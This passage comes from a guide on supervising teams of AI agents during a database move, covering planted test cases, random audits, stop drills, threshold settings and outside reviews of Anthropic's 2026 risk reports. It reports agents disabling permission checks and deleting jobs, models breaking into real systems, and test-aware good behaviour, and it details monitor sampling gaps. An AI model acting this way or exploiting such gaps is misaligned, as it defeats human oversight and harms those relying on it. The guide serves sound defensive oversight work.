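Airports already do something similar with "threat image projection", in which software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and afterwards displays a message that the threat was fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) explains that screeners see threats more often this way and get feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and that the system also measures their performance. Screeners whose monthly results are too low have to retrain.

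The practice is less certain to help screeners find real weapons. Becker and colleagues say that airports have used it mainly for training and monitoring, and that a direct benefit is possible. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases worked no better than having two people check each image. These experiments also used pictures, and reading an agent's request is a different task. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study each saw only one among many harmless prompts. This fits the theory, but Anthropic didn't vary how rare the dangerous prompts were.

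Planting enough cases to keep a supervisor alert can take a lot of the supervisor's time. In the students' experiment, the scattered extra searches raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% with the detector that sends 109 alerts a day, nine of them real, the shop would have to plant about 24 cases, which would take the supervisor two hours to review. The better detector doesn't need planted cases to keep the supervisor alert, because nearly half of its 19 alerts are real. The shop should still plant a few in that queue, mainly to measure how well the supervisor reviews.

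### Random audits

Planted cases cover only faults that somebody thought of. To find others, the supervisor has to examine a random sample of actions that nobody escalated.

Suppose the supervisor checks 300 such actions and finds nothing wrong. The true rate of harmful actions is then probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% a sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time. But 1% of 10,000 actions a day is 100 harmful actions, and the shop expects only ten a day in total. Even if the detector were switched off and missed all ten, an audit of 300 actions would find none of them 74% of the time.

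The audit is more useful if it concentrates on actions that could do serious damage. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 daily actions change live data or permissions. If the supervisor checks 50 of these each day and finds nothing wrong in five days, probably no more than about 1.2% of them are harmful, or six a day. The supervisor should also check a few of the other 9,500, in case some are more dangerous than they seem.

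Anthropic samples its own agents' work unevenly in the same way. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's safety report, says that one automatic monitor reads 25% of the most consequential tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic involving tool use. Researchers then review about 50 cases a week. At 0.2%, a harmful act visible in a single call has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. If it leaves signs in 100 calls, the monitor has an 18% chance of reading at least one of them. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

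Choosing where to look is hard even after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought this could have happened, and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, and noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access.

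The larger scan found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The known incidents tested the scan as planted cases would, and it is reassuring that the scan caught all four. But four out of four is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 40%, and the scan's designers already knew what the incidents looked like.

An audit also can't sample what nobody recorded. In another incident that ai.rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of some old instructions, the agent started subagents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other computing jobs. Anthropic learned about these agents only because of the deletion. So before drawing a sample, the shop should compare its logs with the list of all running agents.

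### Stop drills

A stop drill measures how long people take to respond to an alert and how long the last agent takes to stop. A colleague triggers an urgent alert without warning, at a point in the plan where the agents can safely pause. The supervisor reads it and sends the stop command, and the software records when each of the twenty-five agents stops. Some drills should happen outside office hours, when a slow response is most likely.

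The slowest drill so far is not a safe upper limit. If the shop has run ten drills and the longest took 14 minutes, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the next will take longer, because each of the eleven is equally likely to be the slowest. An action that could do permanent harm in 15 minutes still needs a hold or prior approval.

A drill can also test the monitoring. The colleague could switch off the program that counts orders and see how long it takes anyone to notice.

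### Changing the settings

Before running a test, the supervisor should decide what result would justify a change. If the true catch rate is 90%, 50 planted cases will usually give anything from 41 to 49 catches, so a fall from 45 to 42 is little evidence of a real decline. Suppose the supervisor investigates whenever the hierarchy catches fewer than 40. If the true rate is still 90%, a test will lead to an investigation about 1% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 70%, it will do so 92% of the time.

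The response should depend on where the cases were missed. If the trigger never fired, the supervisor may need to lower the threshold. But if the supervisor approved the dangerous requests, a lower threshold would only give the supervisor more requests to approve carelessly.

False alarms create the strongest pressure to raise a threshold. They sometimes justify raising it, and the shop can check by replaying its logs with the proposed limit. Suppose the order count triggered 40 alerts during a month of rehearsals, two of them real, and a limit of 25 missing orders instead of ten would have removed 30 false alarms and one real alert. At $5 a review, the change would save $155, but it would be a mistake if the lost alert prevented more damage than that. Two real alerts are too few to rely on, so the replay should also include planted cases.

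Anyone should be able to tighten a threshold immediately, but loosening one should wait for a scheduled review and require the agreement of someone who doesn't have to answer the alerts. Any request to loosen a threshold should show the original limit, to prevent drift like NASA's.

The supervisor can give agents more freedom one kind of case at a time. Under the rule from the section on intent, if asking costs $10 and a wrong decision costs $200, a worker should decide alone once it is right at least 95% of the time. A run of 59 correct decisions shows this with 95% confidence. If a mistake costs $1,000, the worker needs to be right at least 99% of the time, which takes a run of 299 to show. For a $50,000 deletion, it would take about 15,000, so the shop should keep requiring approval or rely on a hold.

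These decisions count as evidence only if somebody checked them. A supervisor who approves everything will soon produce 59 approvals in a row. It is safer to hide the worker's proposal until the supervisor has written down their own answer, and then compare the two.

When the shop replaces the model, the supervisor should return to the original limits, even if the new model scores better on general tests, because it has no record of its own yet. The original limits needn't stay in place for long, because the shop can test the new model on the cases the old one was given and compare its answers with the supervisor's.

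The supervisor can then restore freedom in stages. Anthropic did this in August 2026 after pausing some of the riskier exercises in which its unreleased models learn by trial and error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that most training resumed after the company added a new classifier to monitor it. Some high-risk exercises stayed paused until people could review them, and others had to wait for a better classifier.

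### Outside doubts about Anthropic's methods

A developer can run many tests and still not know whether they would detect a serious problem. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this judgment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

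This is the quiet-queue problem on a larger scale. A low risk estimate is reassuring only if the same method would have produced a higher estimate when the risk was higher.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it removed nothing. The review was also relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it didn't test the monitoring directly. Earlier in the year, however, a METR employee had spent three weeks trying to get around Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

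METR had much more access for a second review, on the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold can't warn of further progress if it is based on a test that no longer registers improvements. The Next Web reports that this has happened to Anthropic's clearest tests of these abilities because the models do too well on them.

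Anthropic has also reworded some of its thresholds. According to The Next Web, the threshold for novel weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now applies to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says that its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The change may be reasonable, since "significantly help" is vague, but an outsider should review it because the company that would have to act on the threshold also decides what it means.

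Outside reviewers can't yet settle such questions either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models only to do well on the existing tests. The shop's problem is mostly easier, because a colleague can plant a wrong delivery date and already know the right one. But planted cases would reveal little about an agent that behaved well only when it suspected a test, so the shop has to rely on permissions and holds to guard against that.

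### Settings for the database move

The table collects settings for the shop's five-day move. The values are illustrative, and another job would need its own. The supervisor would be busy for about seven hours and ten minutes of an eight-hour day, with four lead agents to supervise, direct checks on their workers, 19 alerts a day, five planted requests and 60 audited actions at a minute each.

| Setting | Starting value | When to change it |
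|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reports | Workers at 12:00, lead agents at 12:10, orchestrating agent at 12:20, then every four hours | Shorten the interval if problems arrive too late to repair |
| Automatic signal | Every minute, with the number of orders copied; a missed report is an exception | Keep for the whole move |
| Order totals | Count every minute; pause copying and alert if they differ by more than ten | Raise the limit only after replaying the logs |
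| Damaged records | A worker asks after correcting 50 | Raise if audits find its corrections reliable |
| Spending | The copying team stops and asks at $200 a day | Review at the end of day 1 |
| Refused permissions | Alert at the first attempt to get around one | Don't loosen |
| Deletions | Rename tables and hold them for 48 hours; anything without a backup needs approval | Don't loosen |
| Planted cases | 50 in the test copy before the move, then a daily test of each trigger and five requests a day to the supervisor | Investigate if fewer than 40 of the 50 are caught, or if any daily test fails |
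| Random audits | 60 unescalated actions a day, 50 of them changes to live data or permissions | After any harmful action, check similar ones and correct the trigger |
| Stop drills | One before the move and one unannounced during it; all 25 agents stop within ten minutes of the command | Postpone the switch until the agents pass |
| Deciding alone | After 59 correct decisions in a row on one kind of case, if a mistake costs $200 or less | Withdraw after a wrong decision or a change of model |
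| Review dates | End of days 1 and 3, and before the switch on day 5 | Review at once after a change of model or a serious miss |
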